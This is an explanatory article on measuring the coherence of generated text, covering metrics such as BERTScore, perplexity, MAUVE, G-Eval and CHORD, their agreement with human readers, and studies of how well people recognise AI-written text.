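F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the nurse passage is the reference and the violin passage is the candidate. Each has ten content words, and eight of them are the same. If those eight match perfectly and the other two each have a best match of 0.4 (again illustrative), recall, precision and F1 are all (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.4)/10 = 0.88. The irrelevant sentence lowers the score only slightly because the rest of the passage matches.

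Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range, so Zhang, Kishore and colleagues also offer a rescaled version. They average the scores of a million random pairs of sentences to get a baseline *b*, then calculate (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*). With a baseline of 0.80, the score of 0.88 would become 0.40. Rescaling makes the number easier to read but doesn't change the ranking of texts.

The larger problem for stories and essays is that a good text need not resemble the reference. Guan and Huang give an example in which Jack is at a bar. In the human story, he finds a phone and returns it. In one generated story, he drinks too much, passes out and wakes to find that he has lost over a hundred dollars. This story makes sense, but it scores only 0.27 on MoverScore, a metric similar to BERTScore. A muddled story in which Jack plans to "get drunk and get drunk" scores 0.35.

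### Perplexity

Perplexity is calculated from a language model's predictions of the text's words, without a reference text. Researchers often treat low perplexity, which means the text is predictable, as a sign of quality, but Guan and Huang note that human writing is rarely the most probable text. A repetitive passage can have low perplexity because the repetition makes it very predictable.

Perplexity also averages over every word, so a local fault affects it less in a longer text. The violin passage has 18 words. If the nurse passage has a perplexity of 10, and "The professor plays the violin" makes the passage 100 times less probable, the perplexity rises to 10 × 100^(1/18), or 12.9. In a text of 360 words, the same sentence would raise the perplexity only from 10 to 10.1.

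A false or contradictory statement can use ordinary words. Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared metrics in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) and found that perplexity responded no more strongly to contradictions than to harmless paraphrases.

### Learning from damaged stories

To train UNION to recognise particular faults, Guan and Huang automatically damaged copies of human-written stories. Their program applied one kind of damage to half of the copies and two, three or four kinds to the rest. It drew the kinds at random, with the probabilities in this table. The examples come from a story about Ken, who is out jogging and feels "good and energetic".

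| Damage | Probability per draw | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in a different order | 40% | Ken's extra miles come before his decision to keep jogging |
| Words or a whole sentence replaced | 30% | Ken feels "bad and energetic" |
| "Not" added or removed | 20% | Ken did not go several more miles |
| Words or a sentence repeated | 10% | The weather is "crisp and cool and cool" |

UNION uses BERT to read a story and estimates the probability that the story is an original rather than a damaged copy. During training it also restores the damaged stories, which trains it to locate the faults. Guan and Huang avoided using machine-generated stories as the bad examples because UNION might have learned patterns specific to particular models.

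UNION's training doesn't cover every fault. When the program replaces a whole sentence, it takes the new one from a different story, which usually mentions neither the same characters nor the same events. "The professor plays the violin" is a subtler fault because it keeps the professor. The training also leaves out padding in fresh words. Some of the damage is harmless. If the program only swapped the first two sentences of Ken's story, one about the weather and one about his mood, UNION would still learn to treat the result as a bad story.

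### Comparing whole collections

MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, so it can't score the violin passage on its own. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, had models write 5,000 texts for each experiment. The program converts every text into an embedding, sorts all the embeddings into clusters of similar ones, and counts how many human and machine texts fall into each cluster. Here is an invented result with three clusters:

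| Cluster | Human texts | Machine texts | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 10% |

The machine produces too many texts of type A and none of type C. MAUVE measures both errors with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up, over the clusters, one collection's share times the logarithm of the ratio between its share and another's. A direct comparison of human with machine texts would fail here, because cluster C would require dividing 20% by zero. The program therefore compares each collection with a mixture of the two:

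KL(machine, mixture) = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.4) = 0.109

KL(human, mixture) = 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.049

MAUVE converts each divergence *d* into exp(−*c* × *d*), where *c* is a scaling constant. If *c* is 1, the two divergences become 0.90 and 0.95, the coordinates of a single point. Repeating the calculation with every possible mixture, from almost all human to almost all machine, traces a curve. The MAUVE score is the area under that curve, and it reaches 1 only if the two sets of shares are identical.

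MAUVE can reveal a lack of variety in a collection that would be invisible in any single text. But it only detects differences that the embeddings capture. If one irrelevant sentence were added to each text, most of the texts might still fall into the same clusters. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings responded to contradictions almost the same way as to paraphrases.

### Asking a language model

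The most direct method is to ask an LLM judge for a score. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) developed a widely cited version and tested it on news summaries and dialogue. For summaries, the prompt describes the task and defines coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. Under this definition, a good summary "should build from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information". The model first writes a list of evaluation steps. It then receives those steps with the article and the summary, and must return only a score.

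A language model usually answers with a whole number, and often the same one, so many texts tie. G-Eval gets a finer score by weighting each number by its probability:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

GPT-4 didn't reveal these probabilities at the time, so the researchers asked it 20 times and used the proportions. Suppose that we adapted the prompt to the two invented passages and got these answers (illustrative numbers):

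| Passage | Answers of 2 | Answers of 3 | Answers of 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0 | 14 | 6 | 3.30 |
| Violin | 5 | 13 | 2 | 2.85 |

The most common answer is 3 for both passages, but the averages differ.

In principle, G-Eval could detect any fault, since a capable model could notice anything that a reader could. In practice, the score doesn't show which fault lowered it, or whether the model applied the definition it was given. The evaluation steps that the model wrote include checking whether the summary covers the article's key points, but a summary could leave these out and still be coherent. G-Eval with GPT-4 also gave higher average scores to GPT-3.5's summaries than to human ones, even where human judges had preferred the human summaries. Liu, Iter and colleagues suggest that the model may use the same standards when it writes as when it evaluates.

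### Which methods are still in use?

The entity grid and next-sentence prediction are now mainly of historical interest as ways to score coherence. Lai and Tetreault found that grids for ordinary emails and reviews were often nearly empty, with few useful transitions to count. The idea behind the grid survives in Ilinykh and colleagues' 2026 comparison of human and model stories, which measured how consistently a story returned to a few people and things.

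Liu, Zhu and colleagues mention UNION as an example of earlier work, but their main comparison includes perplexity and MAUVE. They also test G-Eval. They report that perplexity is still common in research on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of adding one at a time.

Researchers still use BERTScore when they have a reference text. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) used it to assess generated text about air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. BERTScore suits this task better than it suits scoring an open-ended story, because a question about air quality has fewer good answers.

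The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists G-Eval and recommends it for measuring coherence, among other tasks. G-Eval scores are harder to compare over time than those of the older metrics, because a company can change or withdraw the model that produces them. An entity grid with fixed weights will keep giving the same text the same score.

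## How closely do the metrics agree with readers?

*How interesting and coherent are the stories…* (Callan and Foster, 2023) compared two of these metrics, BERTScore and next-sentence prediction, with readers' judgements of 100 stories averaging 77 words. GPT-Neo, an open-source imitation of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote the stories as continuations of prompts from a Reddit forum for writers. At least six readers, who knew that a machine had written the stories, rated each one from 1 to 7.

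Readers didn't rate the stories highly, giving them an average of 3.42 for how much sense they made and 3.26 for how interesting they were. The prompts alone scored 4.45 for interest. In their comments, readers said that some stories didn't make sense and that the model failed to develop the most interesting part of the prompt. They also found some stories funny, surreal or even poetic, though perhaps by accident, and compared them to the blurb on the back of a book.

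In the lowest-rated case, the prompt describes someone who finds that everybody has disappeared and assumes they are planning a surprise party. GPT-Neo's story is about a former wrestling manager who has become a private chef and is seeing another woman.

Instead of comparing the stories with references, Callan and Foster used each metric to compare every sentence with the prompt, or with the sentence before it. These are the correlations with the readers' ratings:

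| Metric | Each sentence compared with | Makes sense | Interesting | Related to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | The prompt | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| BERTScore | The previous sentence | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Next-sentence prediction | The prompt | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Next-sentence prediction | The previous sentence | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The strongest correlation with coherence, 0.25, accounts for about 6% of the variation in the ratings. With only 100 stories, correlations of 0.12 and 0.15 could easily be due to chance. BERTScore better predicted whether a story was related to its prompt, which is close to what it measured.

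Next-sentence prediction did little to separate good stories from bad ones because it classified nearly every sentence as following from the one before. Even in stories that readers rated below the middle of the scale, 497 of 531 sentences (94%) passed. Callan and Foster think this is because BERT and GPT-Neo had similar training.

The story with the highest BERTScore against its prompt was very repetitive. In the prompt, alien ships arrive, other ships destroy them and leave, and two more fleets come ten years later. In the story, the aliens come again, "destroy the visitors and leave", and then do much the same twice more. The story scored highly because each sentence closely resembles the prompt. Readers still ranked it 15th out of 100, so repetition doesn't always put them off, at least in a three-sentence story.

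### Nine kinds of damage

Stories like these differ in many ways at once, so a weak correlation doesn't show which faults a metric misses. Liu, Zhu and colleagues instead tested CHORD, a metric they introduced in September 2026, on human-written passages that they had damaged in nine known ways.

Like MAUVE, CHORD compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, but it gets its embeddings differently. It puts each text into a prompt saying that the paragraph, "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word:". It gives the prompt to a language model, normally Qwen3.5-27B, and records 5,120 numbers from inside the model, just before the model would produce the word, as the text's embedding. Since the model would use those numbers to sum up the text's coherence, they should reflect coherence better than an ordinary embedding does.

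The program calculates how similar these lists of numbers are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines the results:

score = average similarity among the generated texts + average similarity among the human texts − 2 × average similarity between generated and human texts

If all three averages are 0.6, the score is 0 and the collections are indistinguishable. If the similarity between generated and human texts is only 0.4, the score rises to 0.4.

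Liu, Zhu and colleagues took 500 passages from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit and damaged them in the nine ways listed in the table below. For the first four, a language model rewrote up to three sentences in each passage. Simple rules produced the other five. The language model also paraphrased the same passages without damaging them, because a useful metric should respond more to damage than to a change of wording.

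Each figure is the distance between passages with the most severe damage of that kind and ordinary human text. The unit is the standard deviation of the distances the metric finds between two random samples of human text. Bold figures are reliably higher than the figure for harmless paraphrases. The MiniLM column applies CHORD's formula to an ordinary sentence embedding.

| Damage | Example | Perplexity | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MiniLM | CHORD |
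|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The "worst" media coverage becomes the "most respectful" | 1.1 | 27.6 | 0.0 | **84.3** |
| Cause and effect reversed | "Opt out" becomes "opt in" | 0.8 | 23.1 | 0.0 | **25.6** |
| Broken transition | "…but the moon is made of green cheese" | 0.5 | 21.0 | **33.3** | **331** |
| Topic drift | "Physical education" becomes "chess strategy" | 1.8 | 18.9 | **4.9** | **79.7** |
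| Sentences reordered | – | **7.4** | 24.5 | −0.3 | **358** |
| Words reordered | – | **46.9** | 1.1 | 0.4 | **740** |
| Sentences repeated | – | **62.4** | **56.5** | **18.9** | **857** |
| Sentences added from diffusion models | – | **62.4** | **35.8** | **69.5** | **1,150** |
| Sentences added from other documents | – | **35.9** | **44.9** | **62.5** | **1,082** |
| Harmless paraphrase | "Wrong" becomes "incorrect" | 1.4 | 27.3 | −0.3 | 6.0 |

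Several older metrics couldn't distinguish topic drift from harmless paraphrasing: perplexity, MAUVE with either GPT-2 or ELECTRA embeddings, a measure of vocabulary variety, and Fréchet-BERT distance, which compares the average and spread of two collections' BERT embeddings. MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings responded more strongly to the paraphrases than to the drift. MiniLM detected drift but missed contradictions and didn't respond to reordered sentences.

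CHORD detected all nine kinds of damage at this severity, though it missed some milder reversals of cause and effect. The prompt alone doesn't explain its success. When the researchers replaced Qwen with GPT-2, the same prompt often made the metric respond more to paraphrases than to damage, presumably because GPT-2 follows instructions poorly.

The test covers sudden changes of topic, such as a sentence about chess in a passage about physical education. It doesn't cover gradual ones, such as a passage that moves by small steps from a library to onions. As in Pishdad and colleagues' tests, readers may not notice some of the changes, because a sentence like "You may opt in at any time" reads normally.

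### Why is a correlation of 0.98 less impressive than it sounds?

To compare CHORD with readers' judgements, Liu, Zhu and colleagues reused a study from the original work on MAUVE. In each of the study's 3,240 comparisons, a reader saw two continuations of the same opening and chose the one that made more sense. The texts came from people and from eight versions of GPT-2 (four sizes, each with two ways of picking words). The researchers ranked the eight versions by the readers' choices and then by each metric.

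A rank correlation measures how well two such orders match. Eight versions form 28 pairs, and the last column shows how many of these pairs each metric put in the wrong order, calculated from a second correlation the researchers report.

| Metric | Rank correlation with "makes sense" | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.98 | 1 |
| FBD | 0.93 | 2 |
| MAUVE with ELECTRA | 0.93 | 3 |
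| MiniLM | 0.90 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 0.88 | 4 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.71 | 6 |
| MAUVE with GPT-2 | −0.19 | 14 |

A random ranking would agree with readers as well as CHORD does only about once in 5,000 tries. But CHORD's lead over FBD depends on a single pair of versions. Although FBD had failed to detect topic drift, contradictions and even reordered sentences, it ranked the eight versions almost correctly. This is possible because a larger GPT-2 tends to be better in many respects, so a metric that measures any of them can get the order about right.

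MAUVE may have done poorly with GPT-2 because the texts were only 256 tokens long. Its developers had reported strong agreement with readers in tests with longer texts and larger samples.

Ranking systems is also much easier than ranking single stories. Suppose that three systems write four stories each, and that both readers and a metric score every story out of 10. In this invented example, the readers' score comes first and the metric's second:

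| System | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 6 | 6, 2 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
| B | 3, 3 | 3, 7 | 7, 3 | 7, 7 | 5, 5 |
| C | 4, 4 | 4, 8 | 8, 4 | 8, 8 | 6, 6 |

The averages match exactly, so the correlation over systems is 1. Within each system, however, the metric's scores are unrelated to the readers' scores. The metric gave a high score to half of the stories that readers liked and half of those they disliked, and a low score to the rest. Over all 12 stories the correlation is only 0.14, about the same as Callan and Foster found for next-sentence prediction.

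The metric's errors are large for single stories but cancel out in the averages. If its score for one story is typically wrong by 2 points in either direction, its average over 500 stories will typically be wrong by only 2/√500, or 0.09 points. The averages can therefore show even a small real difference between two systems.

Callan and Foster's stories all came from one model, so differences between systems couldn't raise their metrics' agreement with readers. CHORD only compares collections, so it can't be tested on single stories. A metric that is right on average can help someone choose between two models, but a teacher or editor can't rely on it to tell which of 30 texts needs work.

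Liu, Zhu and colleagues also had two readers compare human texts with generated ones in 60 pairs. The readers preferred the human text to GPT-2's in 48% of judgements, and to text from four diffusion models or similar systems in 89%. CHORD put the three groups in the same order, with scores of 0.17 for human text, 20 and 28 for two sizes of GPT-2, and 51 to 58 for the others. Ranking by low perplexity would have misleadingly put the larger GPT-2 (6.7) ahead of the human text (18.9). Ten pairs per model were enough to separate the groups but not the models within them. All of these generators are far less capable than the chatbots people used in 2026.

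### How far do readers agree with one another?

No metric can match readers perfectly if the readers disagree, because part of each rating depends on who happened to read the text. The usual estimate of the highest correlation a metric could reach is the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the share of their variation that comes from the texts themselves. Averaging several readers makes the ratings more reliable:

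reliability of the average of *k* readers = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single reader. If *r* is 0.3, the average of three readers has a reliability of 0.9/1.6, or 0.56. The highest correlation to expect is then √0.56, or 0.75.

Lai and Tetreault's figures let us apply this to everyday writing. Their Grammarly Corpus of Discourse Coherence (GCDC) has 1,200 texts of each of four types. Three experts and five untrained workers rated each text for coherence. The table gives the agreement within each group as an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters give identical scores. The last three columns show how well different programs' scores correlated with the experts' average. The ceilings are rough because they treat the experts' agreement as the reliability of one expert.

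| Texts | Experts' agreement | Workers' agreement | Rough ceiling | Best program | Entity grid | Readability formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Clinton emails | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Enron emails | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Business reviews | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The programs did worst on the business reviews, where the experts agreed least with one another. Even the best programs stayed well below the ceilings, so disagreement among readers explains only part of their poor results. On three of the four types of text, the entity grid did worse than the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates how hard a text is to read from the length of its words and sentences.

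These results add to the case against the shuffling test. On the Clinton emails, the entity grid scored the original text above a shuffled version 78% of the time, but its scores correlated at only 0.15 with the experts' ratings.

Readers of generated stories agreed even less. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, gave the same task to English teachers and to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The texts were 200 human stories from Reddit and stories that GPT-2 wrote from the same prompts, all cut to at most 150 words. Three people rated each story from 1 to 5. This table shows the results for coherence:

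| Raters | Average, human stories | Average, GPT-2 stories | Alpha, human stories | Alpha, GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | −0.03 to 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Workers who saw both side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The first row has a range because Karpinska and colleagues tested the human stories on three days, with new workers each time. On the second day, the human stories scored only 0.10 higher than GPT-2's. A researcher who tested only on that day might have concluded that GPT-2 wrote about as coherently as people. The gap was clearer when workers saw both kinds of story together, probably because the human story gave them a standard for comparison.

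Many workers seem to have barely read the stories. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. One worker typically took 13 seconds, about a quarter of the time the fastest teacher took.

The teachers said that coherence was the hardest quality to judge in GPT-2's stories. Nobody had told them that a machine wrote the stories, so they spent time trying to work out what the author could have meant. Careless reading doesn't explain why they agreed so little. Each teacher may have found a different meaning, or given up at a different point. Relevance to the prompt was much easier to judge, and they agreed about it more (alpha 0.54), because many of the stories left the prompt almost immediately.

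Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 stories that they had rated very differently. When a teacher rated a story again, the new rating disagreed with their earlier one in about a fifth of cases. After discussion, the two agreed on 80% of the stories, so some of the original disagreement was error. The remaining differences came from one teacher being stricter than the other.

The teachers' alpha was 0.17, so by the formula above, a metric's correlation with their average rating can reach at most about 0.62. The workers' alpha was 0.05, which lowers the limit to about 0.37. A correlation of 0.3 would be poor for the teachers' ratings but close to the maximum for the workers', so a metric's correlation means little unless we know how much the readers agreed. The alpha of 0.86 among CoheSentia's sentence-by-sentence raters suggests that agreement also depends on the rating method.

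As in the invented example, the teachers hardly agreed about which of GPT-2's stories were coherent, but their average ratings clearly separated GPT-2 from the human writers.

### Do language models judge coherence as readers do?

An LLM judge's coherence scores can correlate moderately with human scores even when they depend largely on something other than coherence. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate news summaries that human experts had already rated. The correlation between its coherence scores and the experts' ranged from 0.42 to 0.58, depending on the instructions. The correlation was highest when GPT-3.5 had to analyse the summary before scoring it.

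The experts and the model also rated fluency, relevance and consistency. GPT-3.5's scores on the four criteria were mostly much more alike than the experts' were, so they may all reflect a single overall judgement of each summary.

Hu and colleagues then tested which faults changed the coherence score. They made 18 kinds of change to 1,000 texts and had GPT-3.5 rate them before and after. In one of their examples, a summary of a conversation says that Josh wants to buy a tablet, Brian recommends brands other than Apple, and Josh will call Brian after work to talk about it.

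| Change to the text | Example | Average fall in coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable connecting words | "However, Josh will call Brian" | 0.05 |
| Sentences swapped | The text begins with Josh's plan to call "to talk about it" | 0.15 |
| Spelling mistakes | "Josh wantts to buy a tablet" | 1.16 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | "brands other are better" | 1.74 |
| Wrong person or thing | "Smartphone" for "tablet" | 1.91 |
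| Facts that conflict with the source | Brian says that Apple is the best brand | 2.91 |

Only the first two changes were meant to damage coherence, and they affected the score least. Spelling mistakes lowered it nearly eight times as much as putting the sentences in the wrong order. Summaries that misreported their source lost the most, although a false summary can still be coherent. Telling the model to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 was better at lowering its scores for relevant faults but worse at ignoring irrelevant ones.

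A newer model was more sensitive to the order of sentences. Liu, Zhu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B, the model inside CHORD, rate their damaged passages for coherence and overall quality from 0 to 10. Its average rating changed more for each of the nine kinds of damage than for harmless paraphrases, and more for reordered sentences than for contradictions. However, these are averages over hundreds of passages, and the prompt didn't separate coherence from other aspects of quality.

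The same judge also ranked the systems whose texts the two readers had compared with human writing. Like CHORD, it put human text first, GPT-2 second, and the diffusion models and similar systems last. Within the last group, it favoured the two systems whose texts the readers had sometimes preferred to human ones, whereas CHORD put one of them below a system whose texts the readers had never preferred. If anything, the judge agreed with the readers more closely than CHORD did, but with ten pairs per system the difference could be due to chance.

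*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller comparison. Five models each explained in one sentence what a speaker in an interview was trying to say. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the explanations on five criteria, and human evaluators rated 60 of them, 12 from each model. When the researchers compared the models' average scores, coherence was the criterion that agreed best with the human ratings. But with five models, even a random ranking reaches a rank correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in 24, and choosing the best of several criteria makes a high correlation by chance more likely. Because each explanation was a single sentence, the study also can't show whether the judge would notice a bad link between two sentences. Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to eliminate weak models, not to replace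 human judgement.

There is more evidence on how LLM judges rate whole stories by recent models, but it concerns creativity. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 human stories and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither the readers nor the judge, a single open-source model, knew where a story came from. They scored each story on 11 qualities, of which these are four:

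| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

Readers saw little difference between the two sets of stories, but the judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. The AI stories averaged at least 4.9 out of 5 on ten of the qualities. On six, every AI story got a perfect score, so those scores can't be used to rank the AI stories.

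The judge's scores for the human stories varied more, but they still agreed poorly with readers' scores. Tutone and colleagues measured this with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put every pair of stories in the same order and 0 if there is no relation. The correlation was 0.01 for surprise and highest for elaboration, at 0.31, perhaps because the amount of detail in a story is fairly easy to see.

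## How often do ordinary readers recognise AI text?

Readers without special experience usually do little better than guessing when they judge whether a person or a machine wrote a short text. Their accuracy had already fallen to 50% with GPT-3 in 2021. Most later results lie between 40% and 65%, but a few are above 75%, so accuracy depends heavily on what each group saw and how they had to answer.

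### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) had 780 crowd workers judge whether stories, local news articles and recipes were written by people or machines. Each worker read five texts of just over 100 words, some by people and some by either GPT-2 XL or GPT-3. They rated each text on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated" and commented on their choice. Half the texts came from people, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

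| Texts | GPT-2 XL | GPT-3 | GPT-3, after practice on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% | 57% |
| News | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% | 56% |
| All | 58% | 50% | 55% |

Readers distinguished GPT-2's text from human writing at a rate better than chance, but they could not do so with GPT-3's. Their accuracy fell most for stories. Their confidence hardly changed, and they answered "definitely" about half the time with both models.

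The researchers reviewed 150 comments from the GPT-3 tests and found nearly twice as many about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. Workers often contradicted one another, citing formality, language mistakes and clarity both as signs of a person and as signs of a machine. One who took mistakes as a sign of a machine wrote, "Usually AI has terrible grammer [sic]".

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of quick training on 1,170 new workers. One group read instructions to look for repetition and false statements and to pay less attention to grammar, spelling and style. Another practised on three texts and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. The last group practised on the same texts, each shown next to a text from the other source. Accuracy rose to 52% with instructions, 55% with single examples and 53% with paired examples. Only the single-example group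 did reliably better than untrained workers. Its confidence rose more than its accuracy, with "definitely" going from about 50% of answers to about 65%.

### The habit of answering "human"

The untrained readers who judged GPT-3's texts answered "human" about 65% of the time, although only half the texts were human. The paper's figures imply that they correctly labelled about 64% of the human texts and 36% of GPT-3's. They therefore answered "human" for about 64% of the texts in both groups, so their answers were unrelated to who wrote the text.

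Readers who tend to answer "human" can seem skilled at spotting AI text when a test contains more human texts than machine ones. If four-fifths of the texts are human, someone who always answers "human" will be right 80% of the time.

The same habit can hide skill. Imagine a cautious reader who answers "machine" only when nearly certain, and does so for 20 out of 100 machine texts and 2 out of 100 human ones. This reader's accuracy is only 59%, although 20 of the 22 accusations are correct. Psychologists separate the ability from the habit with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

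d′ = z(share of machine texts called "machine") − z(share of human texts called "machine")

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A reader with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the texts apart. The cautious reader has a d′ of −0.84 − (−2.05), or 1.21. Someone with the same ability but no preference for either answer would be right 73% of the time.

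In Clark and colleagues' study, untrained readers had a d′ of about 0 for GPT-3's texts. After practising on examples, readers correctly identified about 50% of GPT-3's texts but also mistook 39% of the human ones for AI, for a d′ of about 0.28. The practice therefore made readers slightly better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

### The point where a machine takes over

In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) studied detection through a game. Players see the opening of a news article, presidential speech, story or recipe, which they know a person wrote. More sentences then appear one at a time, up to a total of ten. At some point a model may take over and write the rest. Players try to stop at the first machine-written sentence.

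The models were versions of GPT-2 and CTRL, which is about the same size as GPT-2 XL. The players were students on an artificial intelligence course, so they probably knew more about language models than most people. The final data cover 21,646 rounds.

Players stopped at exactly the right sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When a passage contained machine-written sentences, they stopped at one of them 72.3% of the time. But a player who stopped at random would do so about half the time, and one who always waited for the last sentence would do so every time. Players earned five points for the right sentence, one point fewer for each sentence of delay, and nothing for stopping too early. Some students noticed that they could collect points by always choosing the last sentence, and the researchers removed their answers.

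Recipes were the easiest genre for players. Dugan and colleagues suggest that players could check the steps against the list of ingredients, so a step that added cream was suspicious if the list had none. Models also put steps in the wrong order, such as whisking eggs before cracking them. But Clark and colleagues' crowd workers had found GPT-2's recipes the hardest of three genres. The game may have helped players by making them consider one step at a time.

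### Differences in skill

Some players of the game did much better than others, and the better players were more consistent from round to round. The best tenth also agreed more with one another (alpha 0.40, compared with 0.25 for all players), so they were probably noticing some of the same things.

Practice alone didn't improve the scores. One class received a fixed amount of course credit for playing, and its scores had almost no correlation with time spent in the game (−0.05). A second class earned credit in proportion to its points and received a detailed guide to the faults of generated text. Its scores rose as students played (a correlation of 0.53), but it's unclear whether the guide, the incentive or both helped. Among the answers to an exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score, though keen students may have been more likely to read it.

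Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, looked for traits associated with skill at recognising AI text among 187 people recruited online. The participants judged texts from blogs and social media alongside ChatGPT's versions, and were right 57% of the time. They did better on general topics (60%) than on science (54%). They too tended to answer "human", labelling 61% of the human texts correctly but only 53% of the AI ones. The average d′ was 0.40.

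The top tenth of participants were right more than 70% of the time. Luck accounts for part of that, because the best tenth of any group of guessers will also beat the average. But skill was related to scores on a visual pattern reasoning test, which wouldn't happen if everyone were guessing. Chein and colleagues call the relationship strong, though their figures imply a correlation of about 0.3, so the reasoning test accounts for roughly a tenth of the differences in skill (d′). Empathy made no difference. People who used their phones and social media more were, if anything, more likely to mistake AI text for human.

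### Learning from feedback

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, tested whether people can learn to recognise AI text just by finding out when they are wrong. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of human-written Czech texts in many genres and asked it to continue each one in the same style. Each of 254 native speakers then saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by GPT-4o and one from the rest of the original text, and chose the human one. Because every pair contained one passage of each kind, a habit of answering "human" could not affect the results, and guessing would be right half the time.

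Readers who learned their results only at the end were right 55.4% of the time. Those who saw the right answer after each pair averaged 65.1%, even though nobody told them what to look for. Their odds of answering correctly rose by about 5% with each trial. Over the whole session, that trend would raise accuracy from about 53% to 75%, although the actual results fluctuated a good deal.

Feedback seems to have worked mainly by correcting false beliefs. Readers found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that a person had written the easier passage. Those without feedback kept making this mistake, and a few were wrong nearly every time. Readers who are nearly always wrong can evidently tell the two kinds of text apart but label them the wrong way round, which feedback would let them correct.

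Readers who received no feedback were right less than half the time when they chose the highest level of confidence. Among readers who received feedback, the most confident answers were correct much more often.

People who said they often used language models did no better than others in either group. Feedback doesn't always help. Milička and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with online self-presentations in which readers who received feedback didn't improve.

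### Five degrees of AI involvement

A writer may use a model for part of the work. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, took 500- to 600-word introductions from 30 journal articles on healthcare simulation published before ChatGPT existed. GPT-4o produced four other versions of each, with increasing amounts of its own writing. Five researchers and educators in the field, none trained in recognising AI text, each rated one version of every introduction.

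| What the rater read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Human text | 17% |
| Human text, lightly edited by GPT-4o | 23% |
| Human text, heavily edited by GPT-4o | 30% |
| GPT-4o's text, based on notes taken from the original | 17% |
| GPT-4o's text, based only on the title | 10% |
| All | 19% |

With five possible answers, guessing would be right 20% of the time, so 19% is no better than chance. The same score on a choice between "human" and "machine" would be far below chance, so the two aren't comparable. Each row has only 30 ratings, so the differences between rows could easily be due to chance.

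An exact match is also a harsh standard, because mistaking light editing for heavy editing counts as much as mistaking a person for a machine. But the raters often made the more serious mistake. They labelled 13 of the 30 human introductions as entirely AI-written and only five as entirely human. Of the introductions that GPT-4o had written from the title, they labelled three as entirely AI-written and ten as entirely human. If we leave out the answers that assumed a mixture, the raters were right in eight of 31 cases, or 26%, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that they had some of their labels reversed, like the Czech readers, although the ratings are few and come from only five people.

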